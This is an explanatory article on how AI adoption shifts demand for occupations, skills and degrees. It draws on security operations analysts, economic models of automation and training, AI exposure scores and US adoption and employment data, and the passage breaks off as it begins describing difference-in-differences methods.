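# How AI adoption changes which occupations and fields of study are in demand

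## What does it mean for an occupation, a skill or a degree to be in demand?

Labour demand is the work that employers will pay people to do. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes it in terms of jobs, skills and tasks. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change all three. It can take over part of a job, make a skill more valuable, or create new kinds of work. Economists, employers and students have been trying to work out the combined effect since late 2022, and the published figures often conflict.

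It can be hard to tell whether cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems against attack, is in demand. *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by an industry group that Cisco founded, found that job postings in the field were up 9.5% across the G7 economies. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment company CyberSN, found that they were down 26.4% in the United States. Meanwhile, computer science enrolment dropped and degrees in AI multiplied. A school-leaver could use this evidence to argue for or against studying security. Part of the difficulty is that people apply the phrase "in demand" to different things and measure it in different ways.

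### Tasks, occupations, skills and fields of study

A task is one piece of work, such as sorting security alerts. A skill is an ability a person needs to complete tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its framework for cybersecurity jobs, which contains 942 task statements and 538 skill statements. An occupation is a set of tasks that one kind of worker usually does.

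Take the SOC analyst, who works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. Security tools send this team a stream of automatic alerts, many of them harmless, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. CISA's *Cyber Defense Analyst*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, has 13 core tasks for the job:

- monitor systems continually with security tools
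- receive network alerts and work out their possible causes
- tell attacks and misuse apart from harmless activity, and raise the alarm in time
- confirm alerts with other security staff
- study network traffic for anomalies and threats
- spot anomalies in the traffic's metadata (data about the traffic, as opposed to its content)
- identify the programs and operating system on a device from its traffic
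- combine evidence from several sources to judge how effective an attack was
- research and compare warnings across all available data
- establish which weakness an attacker exploited, how, and with what effect
- document serious incidents and escalate them
- analyse and report trends
- write daily summaries

According to Cisco's report, AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps by themselves) are taking over sorting alerts, while analysts check the results and are responsible for the mistakes. So an occupation can lose a task and continue to exist. It can also lose enough tasks that an employer needs fewer people, even though the title on the job advertisement might stay the same.

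Official categories are a poor guide here. O*NET's *Information Security Analysts*, the closest US government occupational profile, has 11 tasks with importance scores, from 85 for planning how to safeguard files down to 70 for training users. The list leaves out sorting alerts, the task that agents are taking over. Job titles also vary. CISA gives ten unofficial names for its analyst, including "incident analyst" and "sensor analyst", and a newer version of the framework on the CISA site calls the role "Defensive Cybersecurity". In Canada, TECHNATION's *Cybersecurity Operations Analyst* (2020), a job standard that covers SOC operators, relates the work to three occupation codes, for information systems analysts, computer engineers and software engineers. Most research on AI and jobs still uses occupations because, as Brookings explains, employment data are available by occupation.

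Different occupations can require the same skills. Cisco's report lists cyber threat intelligence and the ability to draw conclusions from scattered evidence as skills for both the SOC analyst and a much newer job, the AI forensics expert, who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm. Demand for a skill can therefore grow while demand for a particular occupation shrinks. Suppose employers in some field advertise 1,000 jobs one year and ask for AI skills in 10% of them, then advertise 750 the next year and ask for AI skills in 20%. Total postings fall by a quarter, but AI-skill postings, meaning those in which the employer asks for AI skills whatever the occupation, rise from 100 to 150.

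A degree is in demand to the extent that the jobs its graduates go into are. Computer science graduates go into all three of those Canadian occupation codes and many others, so a slump in one may matter little if the others are hiring. Growth in an occupation also doesn't always increase demand for the degree that usually leads to it. The Canadian standard describes a computer science or computer engineering degree as a frequent prerequisite for analysts, but notes that many people have moved from analyst jobs into advanced security roles without a related degree.

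### Postings, hires, employment and pay

When somebody calls an occupation "in demand", the number behind the claim is usually one of four.

A job posting is an advertised vacancy. It records what an employer asked for, and CyberSN explains its own figures under the heading "Postings, not people". One posting may cover several vacancies or never be filled, and many jobs go to people who never saw an advertisement. A hire is a person starting a job. Employment is the number of people in the occupation at a given time, so it rises only when hires outnumber departures. Pay can rise because employers are competing for people or because the mix of people doing the work has changed.

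A hypothetical company shows how widely measures of demand can differ. It employs 40 security operations center (SOC) analysts, 20 juniors earning $60,000 each and 20 seniors earning $100,000 each. In the first year, five analysts leave from each group, and the company replaces them with people at the same level. In the second year, it installs AI agents that sort alerts. Ten juniors leave, and the company advertises 15 senior posts but finds only six qualified candidates.

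| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Hires | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Employment at year's end | 40 | 36 | −10% |
| Average pay | $80,000 | $88,900 | +11% |

A newspaper could truthfully report either a hiring boom or a hiring slump at this company. Average pay rose 11% although nobody got a raise, because the average now includes fewer juniors. Actual pay figures need the same caution. In the United States, according to Cisco's report, security jobs that asked for AI skills advertised a median salary 14.9% higher than the median across the whole field. That gap doesn't measure how much learning the skill would add to a worker's pay, because the jobs may also differ in other ways, most obviously in seniority.

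Software developers are a real example of this. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal report that online postings for developers had grown faster over the previous year than postings for other occupations. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before, while employment of early-career developers had declined since late 2022. These findings don't contradict one another, because they come from different data and cover different periods, but someone who looked at only one of them could conclude that demand for developers was rising or that it was falling.

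### Why entry-level hiring matters most to graduates

Most people in an occupation already have their jobs and will still have them next year, so employment is the most relevant measure of demand for them. New graduates depend on hiring, particularly for entry-level jobs, which are open to people with little or no experience.

Employers can shrink a team without dismissing anybody by not replacing people who leave. According to the SIEPR brief, when AI can automate many of a role's tasks, human resources executives see its effect more in merged roles and reduced hiring than in dismissals. Total employment then changes slowly, while openings for new entrants disappear quickly. At the invented company, the workforce fell by a tenth, but junior hires fell from five to none.

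There may be few openings for new graduates. CyberSN classed 9.5% of US cybersecurity postings between January and September 2026 as entry-level. The share was 7.3% in defence, the branch that includes security analysts, and 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance, which deals with rules and audits. Two graduates with the same degree could therefore face very different odds depending on which branch they apply to.

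First jobs are also where people learn the work. Junior analysts have traditionally developed their judgment by sorting and escalating alerts, and the Cisco report raises the concern that agents are automating these tasks. If so, employers would also suffer some years later, when they had trouble finding senior analysts.

Payroll and survey data rarely record whether a job is someone's first, so researchers often use workers aged 22 to 25 as a stand-in. This is reasonable, though it leaves out people who change careers at 40 and includes 25-year-olds who have worked since they were 18. Recent graduates of all kinds had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. The SIEPR brief concludes that AI may be part of the reason.

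### How far AI has spread at work

Most studies compare the periods before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and drafts text. Researchers typically set each group's employment to 100 in that month and track how it changes afterward. The date is convenient but a little early, because the models available then could do fairly little and few firms were using them.

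AI tools changed in 2025 and 2026. Cisco's report describes attackers using chatbots from 2022 to 2024, when a human still ran every step, and later using agents that can carry out a whole operation. Defenders' tools changed in the same way. A chatbot can explain to a SOC analyst what an alert means, while an agent can fetch the logs, check them against lists of known threats and recommend closing the case. A study whose data stop in 2024 therefore mostly measures how chatbots affected jobs.

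AI adoption is the actual use of AI by firms and workers, while AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. The share of US workers using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

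The official source on AI use by firms is a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. These figures were low partly because the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. It was 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to the table accompanying Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

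After an executive order, the Census Bureau changed the wording again and began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that more firms now answer that they don't know. The 24.6% figure is safer to compare with earlier ones.

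Two-fifths of workers use AI but only a quarter of firms do, mostly because a plain count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census researchers, reports that 18% of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. About 40% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI by October 2026, on Willison's calculation from the Census data. Adoption also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7% for the information sector in early May and around 14% for retail. Workers may also use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

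Other surveys show even higher AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The SIEPR brief favors the lower Census estimates, which come from a national sample of businesses, and adds that weighting each survey by employment removes much of the gap between them. Adoption can also involve little use, as executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

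So far few firms report that AI has changed the size of their workforce. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, Tabarrok reports, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment over three years. These answers deserve some weight because respondents know their own payrolls. But the Census question is about total employment, so a firm that replaced five juniors with five seniors could truthfully answer "no change".

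Nearly all of these figures are American, as is most of the research on AI and jobs, which relies on US payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements. The G7 posting counts and the four-country executive survey are partial exceptions. Another is a large Danish study, cited in the SIEPR brief, that linked workers' use of AI to employer records. It found that adoption had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

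## How can the same technology cut some jobs and create others?

A machine that takes over part of a job reduces the hours needed to produce each unit of output. It usually also makes the output cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and it sometimes creates new work for people. Employers can end up with more staff or fewer, depending on whether the extra sales and new work add more hours than the machine saves.

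### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Most economists who study automation use a framework developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks that a firm can assign to people or machines. When machines become able to do more of the tasks, people lose that work. This is the displacement effect, and it would always reduce the demand for labour if output stayed the same.

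Automation lowers costs, so output rarely stays the same. If the price falls, customers buy more, and the firm needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This productivity effect can also create jobs in other industries, when customers spend what they have saved on something else. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) notes that displaced workers can be slow to move between industries when they lack the skills that the growing industries need. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, the productivity effect is weak, because the worker loses the task but the price hardly falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

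Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as installing solar panels. This is the reinstatement effect.

The balance between these effects has changed over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. With industrial robots, displacement outweighed the other effects. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites the same economists' estimate that one more robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

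### A worked example

Suppose a security monitoring company employs ten analysts, who spend 60% of their time on each case sorting alerts. AI takes over the sorting at negligible cost, so each case now needs 40% as many analyst hours as before. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price of a case also falls to 40% of its old level.

The number of analysts the company needs then depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. If the elasticity is a constant e, the number of cases is multiplied by 0.4^(−e). Each case takes 0.4 times as many hours as before, so the company needs 10 × 0.4^(1−e) analysts.

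Now suppose the AI makes mistakes and the analysts have to check its work, so each case takes 0.5 of the original time instead of 0.4. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Cases sold, compared with before | Analysts needed | Analysts needed if they check the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 10.0 | 10.0 |
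| 1.5 | 4.0 times | 15.8 | 14.1 |

The top row shows displacement alone, which removes six of the ten jobs. Extra sales bring back 2.3 of those jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 and all six at an elasticity of 1. Above 1, the company ends up with more than ten jobs.

Having people check a machine's work makes each case more expensive, so customers buy fewer. Checking therefore saves jobs when demand responds weakly to price but reduces them when it responds strongly. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but the new tasks in their framework also make production more efficient. Checking is more like automation that has only partly succeeded.

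The right elasticity for a real security team is hard to know. If a company monitors only its own network, its attackers and alarm settings largely determine how many cases it has, so it won't investigate four times as many because each one is cheaper. A provider that sells monitoring to small businesses might gain thousands of customers who couldn't afford it before. Attackers who use AI could also increase the number of cases, whatever the price. And the provider might keep the savings as profit, in which case its price wouldn't fall and its sales wouldn't grow.

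### Which part of the job disappears

The arithmetic above treats every hour of an analyst's work as alike. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on jobs and pay depends on whether a machine automates the expert part of a job or the part almost anyone could do. If it automates the easy part, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises while employment falls. If it automates the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

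Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their job, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
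| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, then compared each occupation's listed tasks in 1977 and 2018. The pattern held across the whole set. The number of tasks also had a separate effect, as occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank.

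They acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. Their model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, but if businesses need only so much bookkeeping, they would need fewer clerks as each became more productive, as in the upper rows of the worked example. That alone wouldn't explain why the remaining clerks earned so much more, although average pay also rises if the lowest-paid clerks leave first.

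Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. For security operations center (SOC) analysts, handing the sorting of alerts to AI looks like the accounting clerks' case, with better pay for those who remain and a job that is harder for others to get. But if AI agents learn to run whole investigations, leaving analysts to follow up with users and fill in forms, the analysts would be closer to the inventory clerks.

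### Why beginners and experienced workers can fare differently

Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down, such as a procedure in a manual. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and can't fully explain. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses investment banking as an example. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and noticing when something is wrong takes judgment. Similarly, a junior security operations analyst can follow written instructions for handling a suspicious login, while a senior one may know that the engineer logging in always works at three in the morning.

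Codified knowledge is easier to automate because it can be standardised and used at any scale. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and employers usually start them on well-defined tasks. The same software can therefore replace part of a junior's work and make a senior more productive. Ide says the early evidence on employment by age is consistent with this, and borrows the term "seniority-biased technological change" for it.

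However, in a study of 5,179 customer-support agents, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised productivity by 15% on average and helped less experienced agents most. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, cites the study as evidence that AI can improve the performance of the least skilled workers. The assistant may have given beginners some of what their experienced colleagues knew, which would mean that AI can capture some tacit knowledge.

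Theoretical work by Ide and Talamàs could reconcile these findings. It suggests that AI that can't work without a person mainly helps the least knowledgeable workers, while AI that works by itself mainly helps the most knowledgeable. If they are right, the move from chatbots to agents since 2025 should have made AI worse for beginners, and studies of chatbots may be a poor guide to the effects of agents.

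### How automating beginners' tasks can break training

People usually gain tacit knowledge by working next to others who have it. Ide cites a study of engineers at a large US company in which younger staff who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

Training of this kind is expensive, and employers have a reason not to pay for it because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Juniors usually cover the cost through their work. Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published by Silicon Continent, gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the lawyer's training.

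In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when the training bargain survives. If a fully trained worker produces more than Euler's number (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, the career is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

A simplified version shows where the number comes from. Suppose a junior gives the firm everything she produces and can leave at any time with what she has learned. She will stay only if each year's learning raises the value of her future earnings by at least as much as she gives up, so her output has to grow at the rate of interest. At 10% interest, the most profitable apprenticeship for the firm lasts ten years. A longer one would have to start from a lower output, and a shorter one would give the firm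 fewer years of work. With continuous compounding, her output grows by a factor of 2.718 over the ten years.

Suppose a trained worker produces $200,000 a year. The ideal apprenticeship starts when the junior can produce about $74,000 a year, and it is worth $736,000 to the firm in today's money. If AI can do $60,000 worth of work a year alone, nothing changes, because the junior already starts above that level. If AI can do $100,000 worth, training has to start at that level, lasts about seven years and is worth $693,000. If AI can do $150,000 worth, training lasts less than three years and is worth about $430,000, which may not cover the cost of recruiting and teaching the junior. But if AI also raised the trained worker's output to $450,000, three times what AI can do alone, the apprenticeship would be safe again.

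In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article from the business school where he teaches, Rayo describes a race between two effects of AI. It raises the minimum a junior must be able to do to be useful, and it raises what a trained worker can achieve. Rayo suggests that universities could help by teaching students enough general principles to start above that minimum.

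In Ide's model, training can get worse even if no entry-level jobs disappear. Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each expert who is producing needs four novices for the tasks that machines can't do. Novices want to learn from the best, so the top 25 experts get all of them. Then machines improve and each expert needs only two novices. The top 25 now employ 50, and the other 50 novices go to the experts ranked 26th to 50th, who previously couldn't attract staff. All 100 novices still have jobs, and output rises because more experts are producing. But half of the novices are learning from worse teachers, and they will be worse teachers themselves. The novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future skill and can't accept a wage below zero.

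Ide also describes how the result could reverse. If AI saves experts enough supervision time, each can take on more projects and therefore more novices. New tasks for people have a similar effect. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but says there is little direct evidence on whether juniors are moving to weaker firms and mentors. Both models assume that people learn mainly by working under experts. AI that taught beginners well would weaken that assumption.

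### Does new work always appear?

New kinds of work have so far always appeared, despite fears of mass unemployment from machines that go back at least to the Luddites in 1811. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. It compares successive editions of the index that US Census staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The index added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The study estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

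The 60% figure is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the people with each title. The researchers assumed that if, say, half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers were doing new work. They checked this against full records from 1940 and found that occupations with more new titles had more workers, but the increase was less than proportional. The index was also reorganised in the 1940s, which inflated that decade's count. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a later paper by the same four economists, which found that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

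Autor and colleagues used the text of patents to separate inventions that replaced workers' tasks, such as automatic mail-processing machines, from inventions that improved what an occupation could offer, such as a method for strengthening fingernails. New job titles appeared where there were many inventions of the second type, while automation patents didn't predict them. Employment fell in occupations exposed to automation patents and grew in those exposed to the second type. The researchers couldn't measure new tasks that went straight to machines, which matters for AI because the historical pattern depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks.

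New work has also appeared slowly. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that job titles added between 2000 and 2018 made up 9.9% of US labour in 2018, or about one worker in twenty per decade. Estimates for single decades are shaky. In data from Autor and colleagues, job titles from the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of labour in 2000, while an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin put the share at 4.4%. The two sources also differ on whether the 1980s or the 1990s produced more new work.

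Esposito and Zhang, both of the AI company micro1, argue that job losses tend to show up before job gains because they happen in different firms. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost jobs on balance. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms had fallen behind by 1982. New firms seem to have made up part of the loss later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. In their simulation of AI, a sudden improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by at most 0.23%, and hours fully recover in about the seventh year. These figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, including how much less people choose to work as they get richer.

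New work went to different places and people than those that had lost the old work. Lin found that it concentrates in dense areas with many skilled workers. Before 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, according to Autor and colleagues, it has mostly been in well-paid professional jobs for graduates and in low-paid personal and health services for people without degrees. A clerk who lost her job to a computer in the 1990s was unlikely to become a software engineer, even if the economy added a software job for every clerical job it lost.

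The evidence so far can't settle the question for AI. Esposito and Zhang looked at US industry employment up to early 2026 and found no sign that industries more exposed to language models had lost or gained more jobs than others. They point out that their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. They expect any effect to appear first in the hiring of beginners in exposed occupations, which industry totals are too broad to detect.

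## How do researchers measure AI's effect on jobs?

To test whether AI affects beginners in exposed occupations first, researchers have to decide which occupations are exposed and find job data detailed enough to track the beginners in them. The hardest part is estimating how many beginners' jobs would have disappeared even without AI.

### Scores for what AI could do

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the exposure score that researchers use most. The score covers 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task is directly exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could, on its own, at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. It is exposed with software if the model could do this only with additional software built around it, such as a legal research tool. All other tasks are unexposed.

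The main score for an occupation, beta, is:

beta = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share of tasks exposed with software

Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 5 are directly exposed, 8 are exposed only with added software and 7 are unexposed. Its beta is (5 + ½ × 8) ÷ 20 = 0.45. The paper also reports alpha, which counts the software tasks as unexposed and would be 0.25 here, and zeta, which counts them as fully exposed and would be 0.65.

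In their main scores, Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O\*NET labels core twice the weight of those it labels supplemental. Suppose half of the 20 tasks are core, including half of the software tasks. Beta is then 0.53 if all five directly exposed tasks are core and 0.37 if they are all supplemental. In some analyses, they weight tasks equally. They say this makes little difference to their results by level of job preparation, though ignoring a task's importance also gave barbers a fairly high score.

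The ½ in the formula, which is the weight on tasks that need additional software, matters more. About 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if these software tasks count for nothing, about 19% if they count for half (beta), and up to 49% if they count in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer AI models rate O\*NET's tasks again, using news articles and research as evidence, and then adjusted the ratings to fit observed AI use. Their index has fewer exposed workers than the original when software tasks count for half, but more when they count for nothing. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

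The ratings are rough. Some came from people and some from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the other human raters had experience reviewing its models' answers but weren't experts in most of the jobs. They mostly rated broad activities without seeing the occupation, so "execute sales or other financial transactions" covered both a casino cashier and an online merchant. The humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of labels. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but only about 15% of tasks were, so two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. The humans' and GPT-4's average scores for whole occupations matched more closely.

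The rubric also described the AI of early 2023, before agents. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns of a growing gap between what we can learn from the 2023 scores and how people use them, because policy research still uses them while newer methods get little attention.

Scores that use O\*NET also depend on its task lists, which change slowly because O\*NET resurveys occupations on a five-year cycle. The beta for information security analysts, for example, excludes alert sorting because their O\*NET profile doesn't list it.

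Researchers can avoid relying on fixed task lists by scoring job advertisements. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and rate their exposure to AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39% from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. A study that gives each occupation one fixed score would miss the second change. However, some of the change could come from how employers describe jobs rather than from the work itself.

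### Scores for what people use AI for

Other researchers look at how people already use AI. The best-known source is the Anthropic Economic Index, from the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) matched a sample of 1 million conversations to O\*NET tasks. The conversations came from both the chatbot and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

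Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. In automating use, a person hands over a task, such as a translation, and gives little further input or only sends back corrections like "make it more casual". In complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person uses Claude to learn, develops something together with it or asks for feedback on their own work.

The split between automating and complementary use depends heavily on the product. On the chatbot, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations in November 2025 as complementary and 45% as automating, whereas automating use had been the larger share in its previous report. Among businesses using the API, Anthropic's *Economic Index Report* from September 2025 put automating use at 77%. Coding has been moving from the chatbot to the API, so a programmer's work can start to look more automated because the programmer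 has changed tools. The March 2026 report found a sharp fall in automating use on the API, which PPC Land's trade press article *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributed to a change in how workflows are classified. Small changes in the split from one report to the next are therefore weak evidence about jobs.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* combines the two approaches in a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if it has a beta of at least ½ and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Automating use counts in full, and complementary use counts for half. The score also weights tasks by the time they take. In the 20-task occupation above, suppose all tasks take equally long and people use Claude for four of the 13 exposed tasks, automating two and complementing their own work on the other two. Observed exposure is then (2 + ½ × 2)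 ÷ 20 = 0.15, a third of the occupation's beta.

In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Legal limits and the need for software or human checks slow the adoption of AI for some tasks. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. Observed exposure is also too low where people use other AI products, because it counts only Claude use. It misses a lawyer who relies on a specialist legal tool, for example.

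### How far the scores agree

Theoretical and observed exposure broadly agree on which tasks AI can help with. Eloundou and colleagues rated about half of the tasks on their list as unexposed, and those tasks made up only 3% of Claude use. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people in occupations with higher scores on either measure said AI could do more of their work. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. However, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US jobs.

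Some of the agreement comes from how Anthropic built its observed exposure score. The score leaves out any task with a beta of zero, so it wouldn't rise even if people used Claude heavily for that task. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a hybrid score can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

The choice of exposure measure may matter less when studying employment trends than when counting exposed workers. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, ran the same analyses with five exposure measures from four research papers and got similar results.

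No exposure score can show whether AI will reduce employment in an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Two occupations with a beta of 0.45 could diverge as accounting clerks and inventory clerks did, depending on whether AI takes over the easy or the expert tasks and on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Separating automating uses of AI from complementary ones helps with the first question, but it describes how people use a chatbot, not how their employers will change staffing.

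### What each kind of job data gets wrong

**Payroll records** show whom firms paid each month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with over 26 million workers. Its sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month is large enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. But about 30% of the sample lack a job title, so the researchers use the same person's title from another month where possible. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

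The main sample also includes only firms that were in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. This keeps new ADP clients from being counted as job growth, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed in that time. If new work appears mostly in new firms, as Esposito and Zhang argue, such a sample will capture more of the losses than the gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings also hold when firms can enter and leave the sample, though ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

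**Household surveys**, such as the US government's monthly Current Population Survey, cover people in new firms and people without jobs. Their samples are small, so estimates for young workers in particular occupations are noisy. Anthropic calculated that its comparison of exposed and unexposed workers could detect a difference in unemployment of roughly one percentage point. Unemployment among the most exposed workers was about 3%, so if the rate for other workers stayed the same, theirs would have to rise to about 4% before the survey could reliably show it. Researchers also can't use the survey to link a graduate who has never had a job to an exposed occupation, and respondents sometimes misreport job changes.

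**Unemployment insurance claims** are government records of people who have lost work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from another US think tank, describes a tracker called CAIT. Among people whose jobs are heavily exposed, it shows claims rising for the highly educated, for technology workers and for those in San Francisco, though its creators caution that other changes in the economy could explain this. Claims are a poor guide to entry-level hiring because they don't rise when employers stop replacing juniors who leave or when new graduates can't find work.

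**Online career profiles** let researchers see people's skills and moves between jobs, but people choose whether to have a profile and what to put in it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses LinkedIn data for an index that compares growth in AI-skilled hiring with growth in all hiring. This index can rise simply because other hiring falls. If a country hires 100 AI specialists among 10,000 new staff one year and 100 among 8,000 the next, the AI share of hiring rises by a quarter.

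In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) show that no statistical method can recover AI's effect on employment from an AI activity index alone. Even if researchers had the counts behind the index, a common cause such as a recession could affect both AI hiring and employment. They also compared the index with employment in 24 European countries. A higher index went with slightly lower employment growth, but the smallest effect they could have reliably detected was 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one they found.

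**Job postings** are plentiful and describe the work in detail. Wang and colleagues drew their sample from over 188 million of them. But Wiles and Horton (2025), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Postings could then rise without any increase in hiring, and this error would grow as more employers used AI. This is a reason for caution about the conflicting counts of security postings and any rise in postings since 2022.

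Researchers use **surveys of employers** to learn why firms changed their hiring, but the answers may be self-serving. Brookings points out that blaming AI for a hiring freeze looks better for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits what human resources executives have said elsewhere. But all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews can't show how common the pattern is.

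### Comparing occupations before and after a date

The standard method is to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after a date such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists call it difference-in-differences:

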